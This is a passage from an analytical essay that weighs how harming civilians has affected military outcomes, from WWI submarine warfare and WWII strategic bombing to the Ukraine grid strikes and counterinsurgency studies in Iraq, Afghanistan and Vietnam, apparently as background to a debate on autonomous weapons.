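| February–July 1917 | Sink ships in the war zone without warning | 636,000 |

The number of submarines mattered more than the rules. Germany had about 30 operational boats in early 1915, 52 in March 1916 and 105 in February 1917. In late 1916 its larger force, following prize law, sank almost five times as much shipping per month as the small force of 1915 had sunk by attacking without warning.

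Comparing the last two rows is the best available test of how much the rules limited sinkings. When Germany dropped the rules, sinkings rose by 230,000 tons a month, or 57 per cent. The growth of the fleet explains part of this rise, so the figure may exaggerate the effect of the rules, but some captains were already torpedoing ships without warning in late 1916, which would make it too low. If the comparison is roughly right, keeping the rules would have reduced German sinkings by about a third, a serious loss but far less than the whole value of the weapon.

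### The admiral's arithmetic

The German navy made its own estimate. In a memorandum of 22 December 1916, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the naval staff, promised that an unrestricted campaign would force Britain to ask for peace within five months. He put the shipping that supplied Britain at 10.75 million tons, including 3 million tons of neutral ships. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month without the rules and 400,000 with them. He also expected an unrestricted campaign to frighten at least two-fifths of the neutral trade into staying away. The loss to Britain after five months would therefore be

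without the rules: (5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3) ÷ 10.75 = 39 per cent

with the rules: (5 × 0.4) ÷ 10.75 = 19 per cent (Holtzendorff wrote "about 18").

Holtzendorff expected the unrestricted campaign to deprive Britain of another 2.2 million tons of shipping, 1 million through extra sinkings and 1.2 million through fear. He called panic "an absolutely essential prerequisite of success". For the neutral trade, he was assuming a negative s, because the danger to civilian sailors would keep the ships in port.

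Holtzendorff accepted that the campaign would probably mean war with the United States, but he thought this would hardly matter, because Britain would give in first and there would be no ships to carry American troops. Helfferich, who was also deputy chancellor, disagreed. He told a parliamentary committee in October 1916 that the British could ration food as the Germans had. He also pointed out that the Allies had shipped an army of some 400,000 men to Salonika, in Greece, and kept it supplied despite German submarines. If Germany began the campaign and it failed, he said, the country would be lost for centuries.

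The generals had delayed the submarine campaign for military reasons. In August 1916 Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, the new heads of the army, refused to approve it while Romania was attacking, because they had no troops to spare for fighting neutral neighbours who might join the enemy. Once they had beaten Romania, they pressed for the campaign, and the Kaiser approved it on 9 January 1917.

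### The target met and the war lost

The submarines did what Holtzendorff had asked of them, sinking 860,000 tons in April 1917 alone. John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told the American admiral William Sims that month that he could see no solution. But Britain did not ask for peace. Holger Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* attributes this largely to errors in the German plan. Britain ploughed up grassland, mixed other flours into its bread and gave food priority over other cargoes. It needed about 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry. The plan also relied on fear to keep neutral ships away, but they went on sailing to Britain.

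In late April Britain also began grouping merchant ships into convoys with armed escorts. This left most of the sea empty, which made ships harder to find, and a submarine that found a convoy had to face its escorts. Submarines sank 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy, though Holtzendorff's staff had expected convoys to be easy targets.

The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, mainly because of the submarine campaign. Another cause was a secret telegram Germany sent in January, offering Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war. Its publication in March enraged Americans. German officials had sent it because they expected the submarine campaign to bring the United States into the war.

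The United States entered the war when the Allies were running short of money. According to the report of a German parliamentary inquiry in 1920, which Gay reprints, the US Federal Reserve Board had warned American banks in late 1916 against buying more British securities. Britain could pay for American food and munitions only in dollars. The inquiry thought that the Allies would have had to choose between drawing the United States into the war and seriously considering a compromise peace. Germany's submarines made that choice unnecessary by bringing the Americans in. By the summer of 1918, American soldiers were reaching France at a rate of 10,000 a day. Almost half of those the US Navy escorted sailed in German liners that the United States had seized in its ports, although Holtzendorff had arranged for the crews to disable the ships.

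The loss very probably outweighed the gain. Germany was already achieving about two-thirds of the sinkings without bringing the United States into the war, and it accepted war with the world's largest economy to get the rest. The best defence of the decision is that German leaders thought they would lose a long war anyway. They could not know that the Russian monarchy would fall in March 1917, which improved Germany's prospects just as the submarine campaign was drawing in the United States.

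This gives Blanchard's claim some support, but only through s. The submarine was more effective in action when it ignored the rules, but its attacks hurt Germany because some of the victims were citizens of a powerful neutral country. Britain's blockade shows how little s depends on the amount of harm. Germany's health office attributed 730,000 civilian deaths to the blockade. Later estimates are lower, but the toll was certainly many times that of the *Lusitania*. The United States protested to Britain but kept trading with it. The blockade's victims were enemy civilians who died slowly at home, while the submarines killed Americans suddenly and in public.

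### The same rules again, and the same result

Diplomats tried to bring submarines back under prize law. A treaty drafted in Washington in 1922 would have required a submarine that could not follow the rules to let the merchant ship go, but it never came into force. At a conference in London in 1930, Britain wanted to ban submarines altogether, but Japan and others refused, and the states restated the old rules instead. A 1936 protocol repeated those rules and was open to any country, and Germany joined it that year.

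The protocol covered both submarines and surface ships. A warship could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. According to Bennett's *The 1942 Laconia Order* (2011), German crews at first tried to keep to the spirit of the protocol, although it took away the submarine's advantages. Watts reports that no major naval power followed the protocol during the Second World War.

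The United States abandoned the rules most quickly. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Japan depended on ships for oil, ore and food. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, credited submarines with about 55 per cent of the 8.9 million tons of merchant shipping that Japan had lost. By the end of the war Japan could barely supply its factories or feed its cities.

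This practice helped the United States win, though it had helped ruin Germany in 1917. The main difference was who could retaliate. Nearly all the ships in Japanese waters served Japan, and no powerful neutral had citizens aboard them, so s was close to zero. The practice still did the Allies some harm, because Japan moved Allied prisoners in unmarked cargo ships and American submarines unknowingly killed thousands of them. A captain who had stopped and searched those ships would have found the prisoners.

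### Dönitz at Nuremberg

Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. In War Order 154, he told captains not to rescue the crews of ships they sank. Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) dates the order to December 1939. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the British liner *Laconia* off West Africa, found Italian prisoners of war among the survivors and began a large rescue. Its commander broadcast its position and promised not to attack ships that came to help. An American bomber attacked the submarine anyway, while it had survivors on board and lifeboats in tow. Dönitz then forbade rescue again in stricter terms. He later testified that he believed he had lost boats because they stayed to rescue people, but could not prove it because those boats were gone (transcript, Harvard Law School Library, 1946).

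The Allies tried Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg on charges that included war crimes. His lawyer obtained written answers from Chester Nimitz, commander of the American fleet in the Pacific, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare there from its first day in the war. The tribunal's judgment, published online by PHDN, dealt with the submarine charges in three parts.

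The Nuremberg tribunal did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on British merchant ships. Britain had armed the ships, put many of them in convoys, and ordered them to report submarines and, if possible, ram them. In the judges' view, this made the ships part of the war effort at sea. But the judges found that he had broken the 1936 protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in the zones Germany had declared.

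The judges also found that his orders against rescue broke the protocol. The defence had argued that a submarine's own safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be true, but said the protocol was explicit. If a captain could not rescue the crew, he was not allowed to sink the ship and had to let it "pass harmless before his periscope".

The tribunal then declined to punish Dönitz for either breach. It cited Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Dönitz received ten years in prison for other crimes. The judges did not say that Allied practice had made his conduct lawful, so the rule remained law, but a captain could conclude that nobody would enforce it.

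The ban on killing survivors held more firmly. In 1946 a British court tried Karl-Heinz Moehle, an officer who had passed Dönitz's order on to departing crews. According to the trial report in the Legal Tools database, an order not to rescue survivors because of danger to the submarine was legal, but an order to kill them was clearly illegal. The first part of that ruling is hard to reconcile with the Nuremberg judgment, which did not allow a captain to sink a ship and leave its crew in the water.

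### Mines that wait for any ship

Sea mines are closer than submarines to a weapon that cannot recognise its targets. The automatic contact mine of the early twentieth century exploded against any hull. A convention signed at The Hague in 1907 required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the user lost control of them, and anchored mines to become harmless if they broke loose. Robertson, in *Modern Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea*, explains that states accepted this because loose mines endangered the user's ships as much as the enemy's, and the technology to disarm them already existed. The rule lowered L while barely reducing B, and Blanchard's argument works best in such cases.

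The convention also forbade states to lay contact mines off an enemy's coast for the sole purpose of stopping commercial shipping. A state could avoid this ban by naming any other purpose. By the Second World War, states could avoid it more simply by using new mines that reacted to a ship's magnetism, sound or effect on water pressure, because the convention covered only contact mines.

Between March and August 1945, American bombers dropped about 12,000 of these newer mines around Japan in Operation Starvation. The mines sank or damaged some 670 ships, roughly one for every 18 mines, and the Americans lost 15 aircraft. Some of the mines let several ships pass before exploding, to defeat minesweepers, but none could distinguish a troopship from a ship carrying rice. This limitation hardly lowered their value, because the campaign was meant to cut off food as well as military supplies.

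### Recognition, rescue and the price of checking

Nobody built a submarine that could safely obey prize law. Navies kept using submarines and stopped obeying the rules, and Watts observes that submarines now operate under few, if any, rules beyond those that apply to all weapons. He cites the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who thought the drafters had failed to ban submarines and then tried to make them obsolete through humanitarian rules. If so, the rules were an especially weak test of whether navies will obey the law, because they were meant to make submarines useless to navies that obeyed them.

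The submarine is only partly comparable to an autonomous weapon with poor recognition. Its captain could often tell a merchant ship from a warship, but he could not safely stop the merchant ship, check its papers and look after its crew. Better recognition would not have solved these problems, which included a lack of room for survivors. The two weapons are more alike in the risk they run when checking a target. A submarine had to give up its concealment to find out what a ship was carrying. A drone that radios its operator to confirm a target may also reveal its position, and jamming may prevent a reply. Its user will then be tempted to let it attack without confirmation, even if it identifies targets poorly.

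How much the user loses from that depends on what else is in the area. If a weapon attacks everything it meets and a share p of those things is worth hitting, perfect recognition would save 1 − p of its shots. Around Britain in 1917 and Japan in 1945, p was close to 1 for an attacker who wanted to stop all trade, so recognition would have saved few torpedoes or mines. On a road where one vehicle in twenty is military, the same weapon would waste 95 per cent of its shots, so Blanchard's argument is much stronger there than it was at sea.

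## Bombing and threatening cities

An attacker who wants to stop all shipping gains little from telling ships apart, and some air commanders have believed that bombers likewise gain little from telling targets in a city apart. If civilian suffering helps to win a war, s is negative and poor aim matters little.

Harming civilians might help an attacker by breaking the population's will to fight, by cutting production as workers lose their homes and lives, or by frightening a government into conceding before the worst harm occurs. The Second World War tested the first two mechanisms on a scale nobody has repeated.

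### German morale

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general and the best-known theorist of air war in the 1920s, expected bombed civilians to force their governments to make peace. According to *Bombing to Win* (Pape 1996), Douhet predicted that people would revolt to save their own lives. Germany had bombed British cities in the First World War, but its 280 tons of bombs were too few to test the idea.

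The Allies dropped about 1.36 million tons of bombs on Germany in the Second World War. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) estimated that the bombs killed at least 305,000 civilians, left 7.5 million homeless, and destroyed or badly damaged a fifth of the country's homes. Its staff had followed the advancing armies to collect records and question officials.

For *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), the United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed 3,711 German civilians in 34 towns in June and July 1945. Some of the towns had never been bombed, and others had been hit with up to 50,000 tons of bombs. People who had been bombed were more willing to surrender than those who had not, and they trusted their leaders less. The Survey found no support for the popular idea that bombing stiffens resolve, and the anger that bombing caused tended to turn against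 the Nazi regime.

Most of the damage to morale came with the first light raids. Morale in the most heavily bombed towns was no worse than in towns of the same size hit by far fewer bombs. One explanation was that heavy bombing made people apathetic, and so easier to control. Another was that people with poor morale tended to leave after the early raids, so the comparison may understate how much heavy bombing hurt morale.

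Despair did not stop the war either. By the start of 1944 three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, yet most kept going to work, and it lasted another 16 months. Douhet had assumed that miserable people could make their government stop fighting, but in a police state they could not. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence.

The interviews may understate loyalty to Hitler, because Germans had good reason to play it down in front of an occupying army. But more recent research, described in VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII*, also argues that bombing hurt morale, so that part of Douhet's theory looks sound. The step from low morale to surrender lacks support. The best evidence for it comes from Albert Speer, the armaments minister. After raids burned much of Hamburg in the summer of 1943,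 he told Hitler that a series of such attacks might bring a rapid end to the war. Bomber Command went on to wreck other cities, but none of those raids had the same shock effect.

### Homes, oil and railways

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that British raids on cities did not substantially affect German war production before the autumn of 1944. In the ten bombed cities it studied in detail, output dipped after a raid and largely recovered within weeks. Bombs aimed at the crowded centres mostly missed the factories, which stood around the edges. German industry also had spare capacity, since many plants had been working a single shift and had more machines than they needed.

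Attacks on oil plants and railways had far larger effects.

| German output or traffic | Before heavy attack | Low point the Survey reports |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic oil, tons per month | 316,000 (spring 1944) | 17,000 (September 1944) |
| Aviation petrol from the same plants, tons per month | 175,000 (April 1944) | 5,000 (September 1944) |
| Railway wagons loaded per week | 900,000 (August 1944) | 214,000 (early March 1945) |

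Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks had no fuel, so the Soviets overran them. Germany's oil plants had also supplied chemicals for explosives, and factories were soon filling shells partly with rock salt.

Aiming at industry was not enough by itself. American bombers cut ball-bearing production at Schweinfurt to about a third of its former level in 1943, but the Germans found substitutes, drew on stocks and dispersed the plants. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, more than twice as many as in 1942, although bombers had hit every known aircraft factory. Oil plants were too large and complex to disperse, but the Allies still had to keep bombing them. They attacked the biggest, at Leuna, 22 times in a year because thousands of workers kept repairing it.

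The comparison with city raids also overstates the advantage of attacking oil and railways, because those attacks came when the Allies controlled the sky and had many more bombers. Pape adds that the railway campaign worked so well partly because Soviet troops had taken the coalfields of Upper Silesia and the western armies had brought many smaller aircraft within range. The attacks on oil and railways also harmed civilians, but this harm was a by-product of bad aim and did not help stop the trains. Over the whole war, only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precise targets fell within 1,000 feet of the target.

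Defenders of bombing cities point out that the raids kept German guns away from the front. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reports that anti-aircraft guns made up about 30 per cent of the guns Germany produced in 1944. Diverting guns from the front helped the Allies, but raids on oil plants did this too. The oil plant at Leuna had the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe.

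### Burning Japan's cities

The bombing of Japan is better evidence that burning cities can cut production. American aircraft dropped 104,000 tons of bombs on 66 urban areas and destroyed about 40 per cent of their buildings. Half of Tokyo's industrial output came from plants with fewer than 250 workers, many of them among the houses that burned. In July 1945, larger plants that bombs had damaged were producing 27 per cent of their 1944 peak, compared with 54 per cent for undamaged ones.

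The second figure shows how much damage the blockade had already done. Submarines and mines had cut off so many raw materials that refineries had no oil and steel mills had no ore, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that much of the economy was "being destroyed twice over". The Survey estimated that 5,200 tons of bombs on railways, a twentieth of what fell on the cities, could have stopped most rail traffic. This estimate is less reliable than the measured results because nobody carried out such an attack.

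Japanese morale collapsed. The share of people who thought Japan could not win rose from 2 per cent in June 1944 to 68 per cent just before the surrender, and over half of the 68 per cent gave conventional air attack as the main reason. Even so, the Survey thought most people would have faced death passively if the Emperor had ordered them to fight on.

A handful of leaders made Japan's decision to surrender. Between 6 and 9 August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs, killing about 100,000 people by the Survey's early estimate, and the Soviet Union declared war. The Survey thought Japan would have surrendered by the end of the year without the bombs or the Soviet declaration, but the historian Barton Bernstein later argued that its own interviews did not support such confidence. Pape thinks Japan's leaders gave up because they no longer believed their army could defeat an invasion.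 The events came too close together for anyone to measure their separate effects.

### The V-1 and V-2

Germany's "revenge weapons" come closest to a pure test of the military effect of harming civilians, because they were too inaccurate to hit much else. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft and the V-2 a ballistic rocket. Each carried somewhat under a ton of explosive and could miss by miles. From June 1944 Germany launched about 10,000 V-1s at England, killing some 6,200 people. From September about 1,100 V-2s landed there and killed some 2,750.

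The V-1 was slow enough to shoot down, so Britain moved more than a thousand guns to the coast and raised about 2,000 barrage balloons. Allied bombers dropped over 100,000 tons on launch sites and related targets, roughly 4 per cent of their bombs in the European war. In November 1944 the British Air Ministry estimated that the V-1 had cost the Allies nearly four times as much as it had cost Germany.

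The V-1 is the clearest case of civilian harm helping the attacker. It was valuable because it was cheap and because the British cared enough about the people it threatened to move guns to protect them, which they would not have done for empty fields.

The V-2 was much less cost-effective than the V-1. It cost at least ten times as much to deliver about the same amount of explosive, and it tied down fewer defences because no gun or fighter could stop it. The rocket programme consumed about two billion marks, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died building the weapon. Pape counts the whole German effort of 1944 and 1945 as a failed attempt to make the Allies soften their demand for unconditional surrender. Promises of revenge also failed to convince many Germans, and a quarter of civilians told American interviewers that the V-weapon propaganda was a swindle.

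### When governments give in

Robert Pape, an American political scientist, examined 33 bombing campaigns between 1917 and 1991, from German raids on London to the Gulf War. He asked when a government that could still fight gave up something important. His explanation starts from a simple calculation:

value of resisting = (gain × chance of getting it) − (cost × chance of suffering it)

A government should give in when the expected value of resisting falls below zero. Suppose that holding a province is worth 100, the chance of holding it is 50 per cent, and bombing is certain to do 20 in damage. Resisting is then worth 30. If the damage doubles to 40, resisting is still worth 10, so the government fights on. But if the damage stays at 20 and defeats at the front cut the chance of holding the province to 10 per cent, resisting is worth minus 10. The numbers are invented, but Pape thinks that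 real wars have this pattern because conventional bombs do too little damage to outweigh the value governments place on territory.

To test this he split the campaigns into 40 cases and rated two things in each. Civilian vulnerability was high if at least 1 per cent of the population might die despite every precaution. Military vulnerability was high if the government could not be sure of taking or holding the territory even with extra effort. Leaving out four cases that involved nuclear weapons, his ratings give these results:

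| | Military vulnerability high | Military vulnerability lower |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vulnerability high | 4 successes in 6 | 0 in 6 |
| Civilian vulnerability lower | 8 in 9 | 0 in 15 |

The attacker succeeded in a third of cases, whether or not civilians were highly vulnerable. No conventional campaign succeeded unless the target's military position was also failing.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, repeated the test on cases up to 1999, using a statistical method that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their count of 19 successes in 53 cases. Military vulnerability again made success more likely, and civilian vulnerability had no effect. Whether the target was a democracy also made no difference, which counts against the view that Douhet's theory failed only because dictators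 can ignore their people. Attackers did worse when they demanded a change of leader.

Pape rated the cases himself, after developing his theory partly from two of them, Japan and Vietnam. His measure of military vulnerability also comes close to measuring whether a state was already losing, and losing states can be expected to give in. That objection weakens his case for bombing armies more than his case against bombing civilians. A better argument for terror bombing is the Dutch surrender in May 1940, which came within hours of the bombing of Rotterdam, after Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht. The Dutch army was close to defeat, but the bombing probably brought the surrender forward by days. With only 53 cases, a statistical test could miss an effect of that size.

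### Why states do it anyway

Bombing civilians rarely works, but states still do it. The political scientist Alexander Downes gives two reasons in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006). States target civilians when a long war of attrition makes them desperate to win or to save their own soldiers, and when they want to annex land and remove its inhabitants. Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate.

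Desperation makes it harder to judge these methods by their record. A state that expects to lose will try methods with poor odds, and if it then loses, the method may not be the cause. For Britain in 1941, even a small chance of breaking German morale could have been worth taking. In conquest, however, driving people out is part of the goal, so s is clearly negative, as it is for a force that lays mines to empty a district.

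The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War* objects that figures for civilian deaths are very poor and that Downes equates "civilian" with "noncombatant", although some civilians fight and some military doctors do not. These are problems for counting cases, but the review accepts his basic premise that states have deliberately targeted civilians.

### Ukraine's power supply

Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's power grid in October 2022. By mid-2024 it had destroyed or disabled about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half the previous winter's peak demand. In January 2026 one attack cut off heating to nearly 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, about half the city's total, in freezing weather. The mayor urged people to leave if they could.

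Ukrainians have grown much wearier of the war. Gallup found that 73 per cent wanted to fight until victory in 2022 and only 24 per cent in July 2025, when 69 per cent wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. But Ukraine also went through a failed offensive, heavy losses at the front and doubts about American aid in these years, so the strikes on cities cannot explain all of this change. Wanting talks also doesn't mean accepting Russia's terms. In January 2026, with the heating off, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that a majority still opposed giving up the rest of the Donbas in return for security guarantees, and Ukraine was still fighting that November.

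The effect on weapons production is hard to isolate too. Power cuts stop factories, yet Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones in 2022 to about two million in 2024, and many of them were made in small workshops with their own generators. Germany similarly dispersed its aircraft industry in the Second World War.

Russia has probably gained the most from bombing cities by tying down air defences, as Germany did with the V-1. A long-range attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor about four million. Ukraine shoots down most drones with cheaper weapons, but it has few Patriot batteries, and a battery guarding Kyiv cannot protect troops at the front.

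The strikes have also done Russia some harm, though not enough to make it stop. The first winter of strikes helped persuade the United States to start sending Patriots, and Ukraine responded to later ones by attacking Russian refineries. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over the attacks on the power grid.

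### The threat of devastation

Threatening to bomb cities can achieve more than bombing them when people expect worse damage than the bombs can do. In 1937 British planners expected a German air offensive to kill 600,000 people in sixty days, about ten times as many as German attacks killed in Britain during the whole of the Second World War. Fear of bombing was one reason Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. A year later they went to war over Poland, although Pape rates their civilians as no less vulnerable than in 1938.

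Nuclear weapons really can inflict the harm that people imagine. In Pape's calculation, a loss of 10,000 outweighs a prospect worth 50 even if the chance of the loss is only 1 per cent. The threat therefore need not be very believable, and its value comes from the scale of destruction that the law of war is supposed to prevent.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered whether nuclear weapons were legal in an advisory opinion of July 1996. Watts notes the court's observation that states had rejected the argument that these weapons were too new for the law of war to cover. The court held that using or threatening to use them "would generally be contrary" to the law of war, but it could not say whether this was so in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this, the main question, and the president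 cast the deciding vote. Three of the seven who voted against wanted a complete prohibition.

The United States and Britain had argued before the court that some nuclear attacks could be lawful, such as a strike with a small warhead on ships far out at sea. When the United States signed the 1977 Protocol, it declared that the new provisions did not govern nuclear weapons, and Britain and France did the same when they joined. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Since 2013, American policy has required nuclear plans to respect distinction and proportionality and not to deliberately target civilians, but many military targets are close to cities.

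States plainly value nuclear weapons, and some evidence suggests they are right to. NATO has armed Ukraine but kept its own troops out of the war, and Russia has not bombed the bases in Poland that the arms pass through. But nuclear weapons did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli forces in 1973 or Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, presumably because the attackers did not believe that Israel or Britain would use them in reply.

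Forcing an enemy to give something up is harder than deterring an attack. All four of Pape's nuclear cases count as successes, but one is Japan and another is the Suez crisis of 1956. At Suez, American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than Soviet threats. Pape says that nuclear threats against China in 1953 settled only minor issues in the Korean War. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at extracting concessions.

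A more devastating threat is not always more valuable, because an enemy may doubt that anyone would carry it out. In 2018 the US government worried that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon, believing that America could answer only with huge ones. The United States then put a warhead of perhaps five to seven kilotons, less than half the power of the Hiroshima bomb, on some of its submarine missiles. It also built the B61-12, a guided bomb with a maximum yield of about 50 kilotons, to replace older versions that were less accurate and in some cases far more powerful. Against a hardened target, halving the median miss distance allows a warhead with an eighth of the yield to be just as effective. But the United States has since added the B61-13, with a yield of about 360 kilotons, for harder targets and those spread over a wide area. Critics of the small warheads fear that leaders will be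 more willing to use them.

The case for a negative s is therefore strongest for deterrence, but only while the threat is not carried out, because a state that destroyed a nuclear-armed enemy's cities would expect to lose its own. Among conventional weapons, the best-supported gain from endangering civilians came from the V-1, which forced an enemy to spend more on protecting people than the attacker spent on threatening them. An autonomous weapon might do the same if it were cheap enough, and an inability to recognise civilians would hardly reduce this effect.

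## How civilian casualties change wars against insurgents

An army fighting insurgents needs help from the villagers it harms, so they have a great deal of power over it, unlike the people of a bombed city, who could do almost nothing to the air force. Insurgents avoid open battle, wear no uniforms and often live where they fight, so an army with far more firepower may not know whom to shoot. The neighbours often know, and whether they tell the army depends partly on how it has treated them.

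### Why harm might come back, and why it might not

People angered or frightened by civilian casualties may shelter the insurgents, join them or stop giving the army information. The loss of information can be the fastest of these effects. Phoning in a tip is less risky than taking up a rifle, and one good tip can lead to a raid that stops attacks in an area for weeks.

Joining the insurgents can also be safer than staying at home, as Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas explain in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011). They call violence selective if the army targets individuals it suspects, and indiscriminate if it targets everyone in a place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that under selective violence a guerrilla has a 10 per cent chance of dying in a year and a farmer who stays at home has a 1 per cent chance. The farmer has good reason to stay at home. If the army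 shells whole villages instead, the farmer's risk may rise to 10 per cent, while a guerrilla with a tunnel and some warning may face only 8 per cent. The farmer would then no longer have safety as a reason to stay out of the war.

Civilian deaths can bring insurgents enough recruits to replace the fighters a strike kills. If a strike kills f fighters and c civilians, and each civilian death brings the insurgents r recruits, the insurgents lose strength only if f is greater than r × c. A strike that kills one fighter and four civilians leaves them no weaker if every four civilian deaths bring in one recruit. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, reckoned that killing one innocent person created ten new enemies. At that rate, a strike would have to kill more than ten fighters for every civilian to weaken the insurgents.

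Lyall (2009) sets out the opposite case, that indiscriminate violence can weaken insurgents, in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* Villagers may conclude that the insurgents cannot protect them and are drawing fire onto their homes. In past wars, villagers have petitioned rebels to stop, sided with the government as whole villages, or formed their own militias. Heavy violence can also drive people off the land, an idea that an American general in Vietnam summed up as "No villages, no guerrillas: simple". The insurgents then lose their food, taxes and hiding places.

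The two predictions depend on whether people can do anything to avoid the next attack. A single farmer cannot stop the shelling by staying loyal. The villagers have to act together, and the insurgents have to be weak enough, or dependent enough on the village, to do what the villagers ask.

### Iraq: more attacks within a week

Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, compared civilian deaths with insurgent attacks, week by week, in all 104 districts of Iraq from February 2004 to February 2009. Their data on deaths came from Iraq Body Count, which relies mainly on press, hospital and morgue reports. Their data on 168,730 attacks came from the records of the American-led Coalition.

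Heavy fighting produces both dead civilians and more attacks, so a simple comparison would be weak evidence that the deaths cause the attacks. Condra and Shapiro addressed this by assuming that, in a district with a given level of violence, it is largely chance whether someone is standing at a window when a stray round comes in. Their data fit this assumption. The correlation between a district's attacks in one week and the next was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.04 for civilian deaths caused by the Coalition.

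Among districts and weeks with similar recent histories of attacks, each civilian the Coalition killed led to 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 inhabitants in the following week. A typical incident killed two people, and the average district had about 277,000 inhabitants, so one incident led to about 0.9 extra attacks. The effect lasted two to five weeks. Killing civilians seemed to hurt the insurgents too, since their attacks fell afterward, but this effect was not statistically significant when similar districts and weeks were compared.

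The direction of the Coalition result is more certain than its size. Condra and Shapiro also ran a regression on week-to-week changes, which estimated that each civilian death led to 0.0027 more attacks per 100,000 people, about a sixtieth of the matched estimate. At that rate, the Coalition would have had to kill about 130 civilians in an average district to cause one extra attack. The two methods use different samples, so their estimates need not match exactly, but with a gap this wide, s could have been substantial or very small.

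The pattern of attacks suggests that Coalition killings of civilians affected insurgent violence mainly by making people less willing to inform. After such killings, insurgents made more attacks with guns and roadside bombs, which an informer can easily betray, and fewer with rockets and mortars, which they could fire from a distance. The reaction also came from the more urban districts, where more people could see what insurgents were doing and an informer was harder to identify.

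Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used newly declassified records of tips to the Coalition in Iraq. They found that Iraqis gave fewer tips after government forces killed civilians, and more after insurgents did. This is the most direct evidence that civilian casualties affect insurgencies by changing how much civilians inform, because it shows a change in what people told the army, not just in what insurgents did later.

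### Afghanistan: a slower and more lopsided reaction

Condra and Shapiro, with Joseph Felter and Radha Iyengar, found a slower reaction in Afghanistan. Where NATO-led forces killed civilians, insurgent violence was higher over the following six weeks to six months. A delay that long fits revenge and recruitment better than a loss of information from civilians. Condra and Shapiro suggest the reaction differed because a shortage of fighters limited the Afghan insurgency more than informers did.

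Shapiro said in Washington in August 2010 that avoiding two incidents of civilian casualties would mean one fewer attack in an average district over six weeks, RFE/RL reported. In Helmand province, he said, avoiding ten incidents would mean six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty. He argued that armies do not really have to choose between protecting civilians and protecting their own soldiers.

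His Helmand figure supports a narrower conclusion. If ten incidents lead to one American casualty, each leads to a tenth of one on average, so restraint reduces American casualties over those six weeks only if avoiding ten incidents causes fewer than one casualty. Taking an extra minute to check a target may meet that condition, but sending a patrol into a village instead of bombing it may not. This calculation leaves out later attacks and lost support, so it understates the benefit of restraint, but it shows that s can be positive and still too small to decide how a commander fights.

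Afghans also blamed NATO-led forces more than the Taliban for harming civilians. A 2013 study by Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai found that people harmed by NATO-led forces became more favourable to the Taliban and less favourable to the government, but harm by the Taliban did not produce an equal shift the other way. NATO could therefore lose much more support than the Taliban for killing a civilian.

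### Bombed hamlets in Vietnam

The United States kept unusually detailed records of its bombing of South Vietnam, where it was fighting a communist insurgency, the Viet Cong. American advisers regularly rated how secure each hamlet was, and pilots reported where they had dropped their bombs. Kocher and colleagues combined these records for more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969, counting a hamlet as bombed if an air strike fell within two kilometres of its centre.

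A study of the Vietnam War compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July but differed in whether aircraft bombed them in September. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed were still fully under its control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. Of the hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control in July, about 39 per cent of those bombed had moved towards the government by December, compared with nearly 50 per cent of those not bombed.

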